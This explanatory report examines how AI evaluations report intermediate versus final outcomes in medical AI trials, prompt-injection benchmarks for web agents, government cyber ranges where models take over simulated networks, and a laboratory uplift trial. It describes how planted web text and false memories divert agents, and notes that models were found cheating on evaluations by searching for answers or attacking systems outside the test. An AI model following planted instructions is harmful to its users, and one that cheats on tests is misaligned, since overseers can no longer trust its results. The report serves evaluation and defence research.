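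The trial was therefore too small to detect the sort of benefit the error rates suggest. Its designers could hardly have known this, because enrolment began four days after the earlier study stopped collecting data. They considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but simulations showed that detecting a modest difference would require more than 100,000 patients.

The trial's central estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but its results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The abstract's statement that AI "did not reduce treatment failure" is stronger than this range supports. Even a small benefit could be worthwhile, because running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8 in model use, not counting the cost of building the tool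 and training staff. But a clinic that adopts AI Consult now has evidence of better-rated decisions, without proof that its patients will be healthier.

Asking patients how they feel does not fully solve the problem either. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some patients wanted a medicine they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it. A clinic judged only by whether patients go elsewhere could therefore improve its score by prescribing more inappropriate medicines.

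### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

Two reporting guidelines cover different stages of this research. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, applies when clinicians first use an AI decision-support system with real patients, usually on a small scale. It asks researchers to report:

- who the intended users are, and how they were trained
- how often users followed the advice, and why they departed from it
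- what changes the developers made to the system during the study
- what errors and harms occurred
- how easy the system was to use, and how users' performance changed with practice

In 2024, Penda's staff audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult. They rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none harmful. But clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Before starting the larger study, Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically.

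For randomised trials of AI systems, CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist. Researchers must state in the title or abstract that the treatment involves AI and what it is for. They must specify the version of the system, how it gets its data, what happens when the data are poor or missing, and how its output contributes to clinical decisions. They must also report any analysis of its errors and whether others can access the system or its code. Agweyu and colleagues followed this guideline and CONSORT's rules for trials that randomise groups.

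Neither guideline requires a study to measure patients' health, so a trial could comply fully with CONSORT-AI and use physicians' ratings of notes as its primary outcome.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to UA.News. Patients who consent will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. DECIDE-AI covers this early stage of testing. The test could show whether the system still finds the right diagnosis when its information comes from a patient, but comparing recommendations cannot show whether patients recover better.

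## Attacks begun and attacks completed against web agents

In a security test, the final outcome is an attacker's success, so a report that leads with attacks begun rather than attacks completed can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Leading with the intermediate outcome can have the opposite effect in a medical study. A correct diagnosis and a healthy patient are both good outcomes, so emphasizing the diagnosis can make an AI system look better than it is.

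Web agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which text planted on a page diverts an agent from its user's task. For example, a user might ask an agent to upvote a forum post, and the planted text might send it to the account settings instead. The attack has begun once the agent starts following the planted text, but it succeeds only if the agent makes the change the attacker wanted.

### How WASP measures both stages

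For Meta's WASP benchmark, published in April 2025, Evtimov and colleagues ran agents on private copies of two websites, a forum and a site where programmers store code. The user gave the agent an easy task, such as posting a comment. The attacker could write only where ordinary users can, and had one of 21 goals, such as deleting a project or making a private profile public. Each goal was combined with two user tasks and two ways of planting the attacker's text, for a total of 84 test cases.

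A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether an attack had begun. A program checked the state of the website at the end of the run to determine whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives the main results. The conversion rates are based on the assumption that every completed attack also counted as begun.

| Model | Attacks begun | Attacks completed | Conversion rate |
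|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% (72) | 16.7% (14) | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% (43) | 2.4% (2) | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% (42) | 3.6% (3) | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% (28) | 2.4% (2) | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% (19) | 1.2% (1) | 5% |

Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The last four models completed one to three attacks each, too few to rank them.

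The two measures can rank attacks differently. In a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a defensive prompt, instructions hidden in a link's address diverted the agent in 81% of cases but never achieved the attacker's goal. Instructions in plain text diverted it in only 26% of cases but achieved the goal in 7%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the agent, which worked from screenshots, could not always see the whole address.

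Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on whether diversions or completed attacks are counted. Moving o1's operating instructions to a different type of message cut diversions from 72 to 49 but completed attacks only from 14 to 13.

Diverting an agent can harm the user even when the attack is not completed. In one run, GPT-4o followed a planted instruction to open the account settings, then lost track of it and returned to the user's task. By then it could no longer find the right page, so it completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's.

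### Security by incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues manually reviewed GPT-4o's actions and found that it often began pursuing the attacker's goal but then made mistakes. They concluded that the attacks failed mainly because the agents lacked ability, and called this "security by incompetence". The agents they tested completed only 2 to 21% of ordinary tasks on the same two sites. The agent that did best on these tasks, o1, also completed the most attacks.

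A low completion rate is therefore ambiguous. An agent that recognises attacks may stay safe as it becomes more capable, but one that only lacks the skill to complete them will probably become more dangerous.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used 864 cases to test agents that control a whole desktop computer as well as a browser. A language model judged the *attempt rate*, the share of cases in which the agent tried to carry out the attack, and scripts checked whether the attack had succeeded. GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. OpenAI's Operator attempted 14.1% and completed 7.6%, assuming that its user stopped the attack whenever Operator asked for confirmation.

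These success rates count a case as successful if any of three runs succeeded. GPT-4o's success rate in a single run could therefore be from 22%, if each successful case succeeded in only one run, to 66%, if each succeeded in all three.

The gap between attempts and successes depended heavily on the goal. When the planted text was on a forum, GPT-4o tried to steal the user's files in 88% of the relevant cases but never succeeded. It tried to damage files or data in 95% and succeeded in 90%. Theft required several steps, such as finding a file, copying its contents and posting them elsewhere, while a single command could do the damage.

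Most of the tests started on the page that contained the planted text, because an agent that can't find the page hasn't resisted anything. Liao and colleagues then took 50 of the most effective attacks and ran them from the beginning of the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on these attacks fell from 100% to 50%. The researchers also tested newer models and classified every failure by hand:

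| Agent | Attacks completed | Never reached the page | Tried but failed | Ignored the text | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 11 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Attacks had the same completion rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but they failed for different reasons. Of the 25 attacks that failed against Sonnet, 22 failed because the model could not find the page or finish the task. All 25 that failed against Opus 4.6 failed because the model recognised them as attacks. Opus 4.5 is an example of a model whose ability improved faster than its resistance to attacks.

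The rates are higher than they would be for typical attacks, because the researchers chose the 50 that had worked best against earlier agents. Nobody had rewritten these attacks to get past Opus 4.6, so it might recognise fewer attacks in practice.

An evaluator who cannot classify every failure could give the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary tasks from its user. If the agent fails at those too, a low rate of completed attacks is little evidence that it is secure.

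### How others quote the WASP result

The abstract of WASP's version 2, from 30 April 2025, gives ranges for both attacks begun and attacks completed. The abstract of version 3, from 16 May, gives a number only for partial success, "up to 86%", and states that agents "often struggle to fully complete the attacker goals". The later abstract therefore shows that fewer attacks succeeded than began, but omits the highest success rate, which was 17%.

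One reason to stress the larger number is that agents which readily follow planted text could become dangerous once they are more capable, but giving both numbers would have made the same point.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on a related attack, cites WASP as finding "attack success rates between 16% and 86%" but omits the completion rates. The 16% figure appears in version 2 of WASP, next to the range for completed attacks, but not in the shorter abstract, so the shorter abstract probably did not cause the omission. A name such as "diversion rate" would be harder to misquote than a second kind of "attack success rate".

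### Counting a diversion as a success

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses WASP to test a defence that hides text written by a site's users from the model that plans the agent's actions. "Erring on the side of caution", it counts any attack that diverts the agent as successful, even if the attacker does not achieve their goal.

With the defence, no attack diverted any of the four models the researchers tested. This is a stronger result than a completion rate of zero, which agents might achieve without any defence if they lack the skill to complete an attack. The researchers expected this result because the user tasks in WASP don't require the agent to read the hidden text. Tasks that do require it are harder to protect.

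Counting diversions as successful attacks also makes the undefended agent look worse. Attacks diverted it in 15 to 29% of cases on the programming site and 36 to 61% on the forum, depending on the model. The results table labels these figures "Attack Success Rate", so a reader who skips the definition could overestimate how many completed attacks the defence prevents. Measuring diversion is a cautious way to show that a defence works, but it can overstate how much damage the defence averts.

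Kolluri and colleagues also found that the defence helped agents complete users' own tasks. On the forum, the model o4-mini completed 36% of these tasks without the defence and 64% with it. The researchers attribute the difference to planted text confusing the undefended agent, which is another reason to count diversions.

### What has changed with newer agents

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that there is still a gap between attacks begun and attacks completed, but that some newer models rarely take the first step. The benchmark tested eight models on nine simulated websites, with 100 runs per model on each site. It recorded an agent as *engaged* if it clicked a planted button or link, and an attack as successful if the attacker's change was still in place at the end of the run. Programs checked both outcomes, so neither result depends on a language model's judgment.

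Agents engaged with pop-up attacks in 52.4% of cases, and the attacks succeeded in 17.1% of cases. The table also includes *direct* attacks, in which the attacker adds text to the user's instructions. These have no button to click, so they have no engagement rate.

| Model | Pop-ups: engaged | Pop-ups: succeeded | Direct attacks: succeeded | All attacks: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% | 56.6% | 41.2% |
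| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% | 22.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% | 32.5% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 39.8% | 15.2% |
| All eight models | 52.4% | 17.1% | 31.5% | 20.4% |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 engaged with pop-ups about equally often, but the attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-4o. The engagement rate alone would not have shown most of this difference. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 improved at the first stage, by engaging with attacks less often. This is more reassuring than an agent that engages with an attack but loses track before completing it, although direct attacks still succeeded against both models about a third of the time or more.

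The totals are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Sonnet 5.5 engaged in 1.9% of cases across all four kinds of webpage attack, and its overall attack success rate is 15.2%. The engagement rate covers only webpage attacks, while the success rate also includes direct attacks, which account for at least 90% of the successes against this model.

Even webpage attacks can succeed without a click. Instructions placed in ordinary page content succeeded against Sonnet 5.5 in 2.2% of cases, although it never clicked the planted link. Dividing successes by engagements therefore does not give a true conversion rate.

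The definition of success also leaves out some harm, because Huang and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the agent makes the attacker's change and then reverses it. This is reasonable for a changed setting but less so for a message that somebody may already have read. Attacks also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed, from 61.9% to 44.4%.

### Whether the attacker adapts and what the attacker wants

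An attacker whose planted instructions fail can rewrite them and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, using planted instructions collected mostly from real websites. Each task started with the original instructions. If they failed, language models used the agent's response to rewrite them, for up to 64 attempts per task.

The researchers also distinguished attacks meant to change the agent's answer to its user from attacks meant to change the state of an application, such as the user's files or messages. The table shows four of the seven agents.

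| Agent | Original text | After adaptation | Adapted: change an answer | Adapted: change the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Of the seven agents, GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the original text, but adapted attacks worked on it more than twice as often as on Sonnet 5. Testing only the original text would make all these agents look safe and roughly equal.

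The adapted figures are the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked, so they reflect both better text and more attempts. If each of 64 attempts against Sonnet 5 had an independent 2.1% chance of success, at least one would work on about 74% of tasks, but the adapted attacks worked on only 30.7%. The attempts were clearly not independent, and on many tasks, every version of the attack failed.

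ANGLER isolates the effect of adaptation better because both of its attackers had the same number of runs. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 20.4% of runs, compared with 15.2% for one that chose randomly among the available attacks. This smaller difference is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, since ANGLER counts individual runs and its random attacker already used varied text.

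The type of goal matters almost as much as adaptation. For Sonnet 5, the rate was five times as high when the goal was to change an answer as when it was to change the state. The overall rate of 30.7% is closer to the higher figure because roughly 70% of the tasks had answer goals. If the two types of goal had been equally common, the overall rate would have been about 24%.

Which kind matters more depends on how the agent is used. A company whose agent can make payments will care most about changes of state. For someone who asks an agent which medicine to take, a false answer may be more serious, though it does harm only if the person acts on it.

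Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could detect planted instructions. This intermediate measure for a defence was a weak guide to behaviour. In 74% of the cases where a model followed planted text during a task, the same model had flagged that text as an attack in a separate test.

Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the attack on 19.7% of pages in a test where another language model judged whether the agent's answer or actions had followed the planted text. In a different test, where a program checked whether the original text had achieved a specific goal, the rate was 2.1%. The two tests used different samples and set-ups, so these figures can't be used to calculate how often a followed attack achieved its goal. Comparing such results requires checking what each evaluator counted.

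### Building an end-to-end rate from its stages

Some attacks unfold over more than one conversation. Researchers can measure each stage separately and multiply the rates. In the study of false memories by Pulipaka and colleagues, a document causes an AI assistant to store a false memory about its user. The attack works only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and then acts on it:

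P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate after the first covers only the cases that passed the previous stage. The table applies the formula to attacks meant to make the assistant take a harmful action, such as uploading private files. In these cases, the assistant stores its own memories, and the later conversations are on a related topic.

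| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The abstract reports that the false memories, once retrieved, led to the attacker's intended actions in 60 to 89% of cases. The 60% is for Sonnet 4.6, which stored so few of the memories that a whole attack would succeed only about 4% of the time. Treating the 60% as the chance that an attack succeeds would overstate it about 16-fold.

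Evaluations therefore need to state the denominator of each rate. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, the assistant stores 50 memories, retrieves 40 of them and acts on 20. The conditional rates, each a share of the previous stage, are 50%, 80% and 50%, and multiplying them gives the correct overall rate of 20%. As shares of all 100 attacks, the results are 50%, 40% and 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%, one-fifth of the true rate.

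The introduction to the memory study mistakenly gives 60 to 89% as the rate at which assistants *retrieved* the false memories. According to the results table, they retrieved 94 to 98% on related topics, and 60 to 89% is the share they acted on after retrieval.

Even with the right denominators, multiplying the success rates of two stages can give the wrong overall rate if the cases that pass the first stage are more or less likely than the rest to pass the second. Suppose half of the false memories are mild and half are extreme. An assistant stores 90% of the mild ones and would act on 90% of them, but both rates are 10% for the extreme ones. Tested separately on all the memories, each stage has a success rate of 50%, so the product is 25%. The true success rate is 41%, because the assistant mostly stores the memories it would act on. If it would act on 10% of the mild memories and 90% of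 the extreme ones instead, the product would still be 25%, but the true rate would be 9%.

The memory study is exposed to this problem because it tested the later stages on a standard set of memories, whether or not the attack had planted them. When a model refused a direct request to save a memory, the study used the wording that a more compliant model had saved. The 60% rate for Sonnet 4.6 is therefore largely based on memories that the attack could not have planted.

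Pulipaka and colleagues also followed attacks through the whole chain. For harmful actions on related topics, between 3.0% and 66.0% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Multiplying the rates for the individual stages gives 79% for GPT-5.4, which is above that range. If the complete runs stored memories in the same way, this calculation overestimated the risk for that model by at least 13 percentage points.

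The success rate also depends on which later conversations the evaluator includes. In conversations on unrelated topics, at most 5% of whole attacks led to the harmful action. If a model's rates are 66% on related topics and 5% on unrelated ones, and a tenth of a user's conversations are related, the average rate per conversation is about 11%. But a stored memory can affect many conversations, so the chance that the attack eventually works on that user could be much higher.

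## Steps completed and full takeover in simulated network attacks

An attack on a company's network can take dozens of steps, and evaluators can safely run a full attack only in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into or take over. On its best-known range, AISI reports how many steps a model completes and how often it takes over the whole network. In April 2026, one model completed an average of 69% of the steps but took over the network in 30% of its runs.

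### The Last Ones

That range, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 sequential steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in. It works alone until it finishes or uses up its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program checks which steps the model has completed. The model is told only whether it has finished the whole attack.

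The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. Nobody monitors it or responds to the attack, it has no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the goal. Full takeover is the final outcome of the test, but it is therefore only an intermediate measure of whether a model could attack a well-defended company. After the first takeover, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it had access to them.

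### Comparing models at the same token budget

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

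AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with the larger budget. It completed an average of 22 steps and became the first model to take over the network, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same budget, so Mythos Preview's average was about 38% higher. Comparing it with the earlier figure of 9.8 for Opus 4.6 would wrongly suggest that the average had more than doubled, because that figure came from a smaller budget.

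In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In July, CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The table combines these results with an average for GPT-5.5 that The Decoder took from AISI's chart.

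| Model | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 million | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None in 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 22 | 2 in 10, later given as 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 in 10 |

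The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps by July, and the best results were 6 and 7 takeovers in 10 runs.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budget. Scores at the low end show what an attacker with little money could do, and scores at the high end show what a well-funded one could do. In this case, the high end was a run of 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Most attackers could afford that, so the larger budget is more relevant for judging risk.

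### What an average number of steps hides

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which completed all 32 steps and took over the network. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The average would also have been 22 if all ten runs had stopped at step 22 and none had taken over the network.

The number of takeovers is hard to predict from the average number of steps completed. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which may mean that the later steps are harder. It could also be chance, since a model with a 21% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

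Ten runs are also too few to measure the takeover rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 takeovers in 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this range could therefore be due to chance. Part of the evidence that the newer version is stronger comes from a second range, which it completed and the earlier version did not.

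Even a takeover rate of 30% could be serious, because an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest, but The Last Ones does not simulate this.

### Weighting steps by expert time

Counting steps treats them all as equal, although some take a human expert much longer than others. The best run in the comparison of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The researchers estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 hours, out of 14 hours for the whole attack. Measured by time,

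share of expert time = expert hours for completed steps / expert hours for all steps

which gives 6/14, or 43%. The 22 completed steps would take an expert an average of 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten an average of 48 minutes. The run had finished more than two thirds of the steps but less than half of the work.

Weighting steps by time also distinguishes between sets of runs with the same average number of steps. Suppose an expert takes 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. Ten runs that all stop after step 22 complete 42% of the expert's work. If three runs finish and the other seven stop at about step 18, as Mythos Preview's runs did on average, the average is still about 22 steps, but the share of work completed is 54%.

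These weights are uncertain because the hours are estimates. By April, AISI had raised its estimate of the time an expert would need for the whole attack from 14 hours to 20. The best early run would have completed 30% of the work if all the added time belonged to the last ten steps, and still 43% if every step's estimate had grown in proportion.

Expert time is a reasonable measure of how much skilled labour a model could save an attacker. It is a weaker guide to how close the model is to finishing the attack because, as AISI points out, AI systems struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. Neither measure shows how much damage an attacker could do after a given step. To show that, an evaluator would have to report which systems or data the model had reached.

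### Progress before the first takeover

The main advantage of the step count was that it showed improvement while no model could complete the attack. The takeover rate was zero for all seven models in the first comparison, so it could not distinguish GPT-4o, which barely got started, from Opus 4.6.

The step count gave a useful warning but was a poor guide to timing. At 10 million tokens, the average had risen by about 8 steps in 18 months. Extending that trend in a straight line would have put the average run at step 32 about four years later. But Mythos Preview took over the network within two months of the release of Opus 4.6. The larger token budget gave a better warning, since Opus 4.6 already averaged 16 steps with that budget and at least one run in the comparison had reached step 22. Forecasters also needed to look at the best runs, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

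The number of steps completed does not show why a model stopped. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An evaluator could test these explanations by starting the model just before the difficult step. If it then succeeds, a lack of skill at that step probably wasn't what stopped it earlier.

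Researchers have given partial credit in smaller hacking exercises for the same reason. In *capture-the-flag* exercises, the attacker proves success by retrieving a piece of text, the flag, hidden on the target machine. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) tested ten models on ten such exercises, with three runs of each. In preliminary tests, no agent gained the full control needed to retrieve the final flag in any exercise, so the researchers divided each exercise into checkpoints, such as recovering a password, based on solutions published online. The models' average scores ranged from 5% to 35%, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max scoring highest. The study excluded expensive models, so the strongest models of the time would probably have scored well above 35%.

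These scores depend on how the researchers assigned the checkpoints. Human raters initially needed several hours to assess one run, so the team had one language model summarise each run and another judge the summary. The best pair of models agreed with human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other (kappa of 0.72 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model judged them. An agent could lose credit for finding a valid route missing from the published solution, although the team saw no such case in its manual review.

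A limit on run length can also lower partial scores. Al-Kaswan and colleagues allowed each agent at most 60 actions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an average of 57. Some of its runs may have ended too soon, but the study found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost.

The assessment of Kimi K3 also used partial credit. It included ExploitBench, a test with 41 known security flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench awards credit for stages between triggering a flaw and the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws. The leading models reached it on an average of 20. The caption of CAISI's chart calls the score a "success rate", so a reader could easily mistake 32% for the share of flaws for which Kimi K3 wrote a complete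 attack.

### Cooling Tower and the part a model never reached

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the first comparison completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete the range either.

An attacker on this range must get through ordinary office computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems. AISI therefore cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The security test of Gemini 2.5 Flash described in the first section had the same problem, because the model rarely reached the stage that seemed to defeat it.

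A model that cannot get through the office systems could still pose a risk if it is skilled at attacking the industrial part, because a human attacker could get through the office systems and leave the rest to the model. If no run reaches the industrial part, an evaluator has to start some runs there to measure that risk.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. In those runs, it completed both the office and industrial parts. AISI had published the earlier failure about a month before, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat that failure as evidence that the model could not attack industrial systems.

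### Zero Energy and its single objective

Because models could now complete both ranges, AISI built harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

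Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. It therefore has no fixed list of steps to count. AISI instead gave the models one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. The table gives the results from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

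| Model | Runs that reached the objective | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Excluding that run is reasonable and makes little difference, since counting it as a failure would still give a success rate of 92%. The success rates do not distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much time and money as GPT-6 Astra.

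The single objective was harder to misinterpret than a step count, but the published results went from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next, so readers could not have used them to anticipate the success. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that it had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

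Partial credit for GPT-5.6 Sol might have shown whether it failed at the start or near the end. Evaluators can award partial credit without planning a route in advance, by checking which parts of the network the model controls at each point in the attack. Partial credit might not have improved AISI's forecast, because AISI first used the range on models that could already solve it.

### The stage that the models skipped

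AISI intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break into machines exposed to the outside before they could reach the internal ones. But an error in the network's configuration let the models reach the internal systems directly, though they still had no login details. AISI described this starting point as "a position of assumed compromise".

The test therefore showed only that the Astra models could take control of the research division after somebody had given them a way in. All 23 of their completed runs ended in control, but reporting that outcome alone is misleading because it would normally imply that the models could manage every earlier stage. If the models always succeed once inside, their chance of completing the intended attack equals their chance of breaking in from outside. The test provides no estimate of that chance, which could be close to one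 or much lower.

An intermediate checkpoint for taking control of an outward-facing machine would have shown that a run could reach the objective without passing through the intended first stage. The evaluator would have to record each checkpoint separately, because a score that gives credit for every step before the furthest one reached doesn't distinguish skipped stages from completed ones.

AISI disclosed the error and plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. This is better than only fixing the error, because companies need to know both whether a model can break in and what it could do with stolen access. Some news reports missed this distinction. Engadget wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try", but the test did not measure whether the model could break in.

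Models can also reach an objective through a deliberate shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. AISI therefore reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which rules out some of these shortcuts, but a model could still exploit an unintended opening in the network itself.

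### Other limits on the Zero Energy result

AISI turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This is appropriate for finding out what a model can do, but users of the public versions would face refusals and monitoring. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user could carry out such an attack.

The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut out an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given a good team time to respond. AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines did not have security updates from September 2026 onwards.

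The goal was also narrow, because the models only had to recover the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. An attacker who wanted to find and remove valuable research, stay hidden or disrupt the company's work would have had more to do. The simulated company was small and had no real users, old systems or cloud services, whereas most organisations rely on the cloud.

Some test conditions may have made the result too low. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the models, and said that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it. It described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That description is fair for attacks from inside a network like this one, but not for attacks on a defended network, where the success rate could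 be much lower.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the weak security the NCSC often finds. Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those networks, so not all of its unrealistic features make it an easier target.

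Results on real software also suggest caution about the perfect scores. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the most difficult category.

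## Laboratory steps reached and whole procedures completed by novices

A model can attack a simulated network alone, but making a virus still requires a person to keep cells alive and handle tiny volumes of liquid. Evaluators of biological risk therefore measure *uplift*, how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. They use harmless materials. The largest public trial of this kind did not find that AI helped more novices complete its core laboratory tasks, though there were signs that novices with AI got further through them.

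### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., February 2026) reports the results of the trial, which Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked independently in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions.

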